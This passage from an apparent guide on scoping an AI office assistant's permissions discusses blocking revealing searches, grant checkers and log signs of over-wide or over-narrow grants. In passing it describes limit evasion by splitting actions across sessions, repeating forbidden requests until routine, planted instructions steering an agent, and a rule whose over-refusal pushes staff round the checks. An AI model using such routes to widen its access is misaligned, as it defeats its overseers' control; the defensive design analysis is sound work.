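The calls were chosen to show what each layer does, so this count illustrates the design and is not evidence for it. Small changes to the grant would change the count. If the bank had accepted payments only to approved supplier accounts, with a limit of £6,000 per supplier each month, the tool layer would also have refused the fifth and ninth calls. Parkinson and colleagues give a similar warning about their own worked example, whose settings they chose to make the system's behaviour visible.

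### Keeping the takeover secret

Each of the three web searches is a reasonable way to check on a supplier. Recent accounts suggest that it is in business, a list of directors shows whether they have all resigned, and a new secured debt may be a sign of trouble. Together, the searches also look like the start of a takeover, because a buyer wants to know what a company earns, who runs it and which lenders have a claim on its property.

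The activity limit doesn't prevent this, because every search serves the stated purpose. Gurung and colleagues showed that a model can infer private facts from a series of harmless-looking searches, so a search company could plausibly do the same. Rule (c) therefore blocks whichever search would make the inference possible.

A list like Muruaga's would miss this combination if it treated all three calls as "search the web". The software has to classify searches by topic, which is harder and will sometimes go wrong. The record also has to carry over between tasks. Muruaga found that an attacker could get around the limits by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the system's memory restarted between sessions. The assistant could do the same by accident if it looked up the accounts in March, the directors in April and the debts in May.

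The rule will wrongly block some careful work. Suppose the company is about to pay a new packaging supplier £50,000 in advance. An employee should probably check all three things, but the assistant would refuse the third search even though nobody plans to buy that supplier. The employee might then run it in an ordinary browser. Doing the same for Harrow Print would give the search company the information that the rule was meant to withhold.

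The company therefore needs someone who knows about the takeover to approve exceptions. That person should handle exceptions for every supplier, because sending only the Harrow Print requests to a director would itself be a clue. The refusal should give only the general rule as its reason.

A stricter rule would refuse the second search because accounts and directors together already suggest unusual interest, but it would also block more of the ordinary checks. The company could choose between the two rules by giving sample searches to a separate model and asking what it infers, much as Gurung and colleagues did. It should run that model on its own computers so that the test doesn't leak the searches.

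The best solution is to ask a less revealing question. The grant requires the assistant to find out only whether Harrow Print is still trading, and a single search for its status on the company register should answer that. The search company then learns only that somebody asked whether the printer was in business.

The assistant has to name Harrow Print to search for it, so it can't leave out the company's name as Gurung and colleagues' privacy-trained agent usually did. But the company using the assistant could check the status of all 20 of its approved suppliers on the first of every month, so that the search for Harrow Print would not stand out. If the register offers a downloadable list of active companies, the assistant could search a local copy without revealing which supplier it was checking.

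### Signs that a grant is too wide or too narrow

Software can find some mistakes in a grant before the assistant starts work. Suppose the company adds a term that lets the assistant email Harrow Print about a missing invoice number. The tool list allows email only to colleagues, so the assistant could never use this permission. Suresh and Gao built a checker that looks for such conflicts, and for dangerous combinations that a policy does not prohibit. In a customer-service policy, it found that the agent could never delete a customer's record, because the rules required the agent to have another permission first but prohibited holding that permission together with the permission to delete.

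Other mistakes appear only in use. Silverlock proposes comparing each task template with the log. A permission that goes unused in many successful runs may be unnecessary. Repeated refusals may mean that the grant is too narrow, but only if they cause tasks to fail, the request fits the task's definition, and the resource's owner supports it.

Parkinson and colleagues would count how often an agent borrows the same extra permission. If it does so in enough recent tasks, the owner considers making the permission permanent. They stress that frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, but not that holding it all the time is safe.

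For the office assistant, the signs might include these:

| What the company notices | Likely problem | What to check before changing the grant |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has not viewed the company account in 30 successful payment tasks | Too wide | Whether it needs the account when a payment's outcome is unclear |
| The ceiling is £4,800, but similar tasks rarely cost more than £1,000 | Too wide | Whether one month is much busier than the others |
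| Most of the messages it opens have nothing to do with the task | Too wide | Whether the mail search could match more details |
| A payment token still works after the summary has gone out | Too wide | Whether the bank hears when a task ends |
| The same exception needs approval every month | Too narrow | Whether people approve it for a good reason or out of habit |
| Tasks fail when a supplier starts using a new email address | Too narrow | Whether the new address is genuine |
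| Employees switch off checks or do the refused step themselves | Too narrow | Which refusal they are trying to avoid |

A person should review these signs, because the log can mislead. As Silverlock points out, an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. An approved change should apply only to later tasks, so that an agent can't widen its current grant by failing repeatedly.

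A grant that is too narrow can also lead people to remove the limits altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Fewer prompts could therefore mean that the grant fits the work better or that employees have stopped using it.

Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. A company could use a similar threshold to pause the office assistant and alert someone. Three refusals in a row might mean that the grant omits an ordinary step, or that a planted instruction is steering the assistant, so somebody should read the log before adding any permissions.
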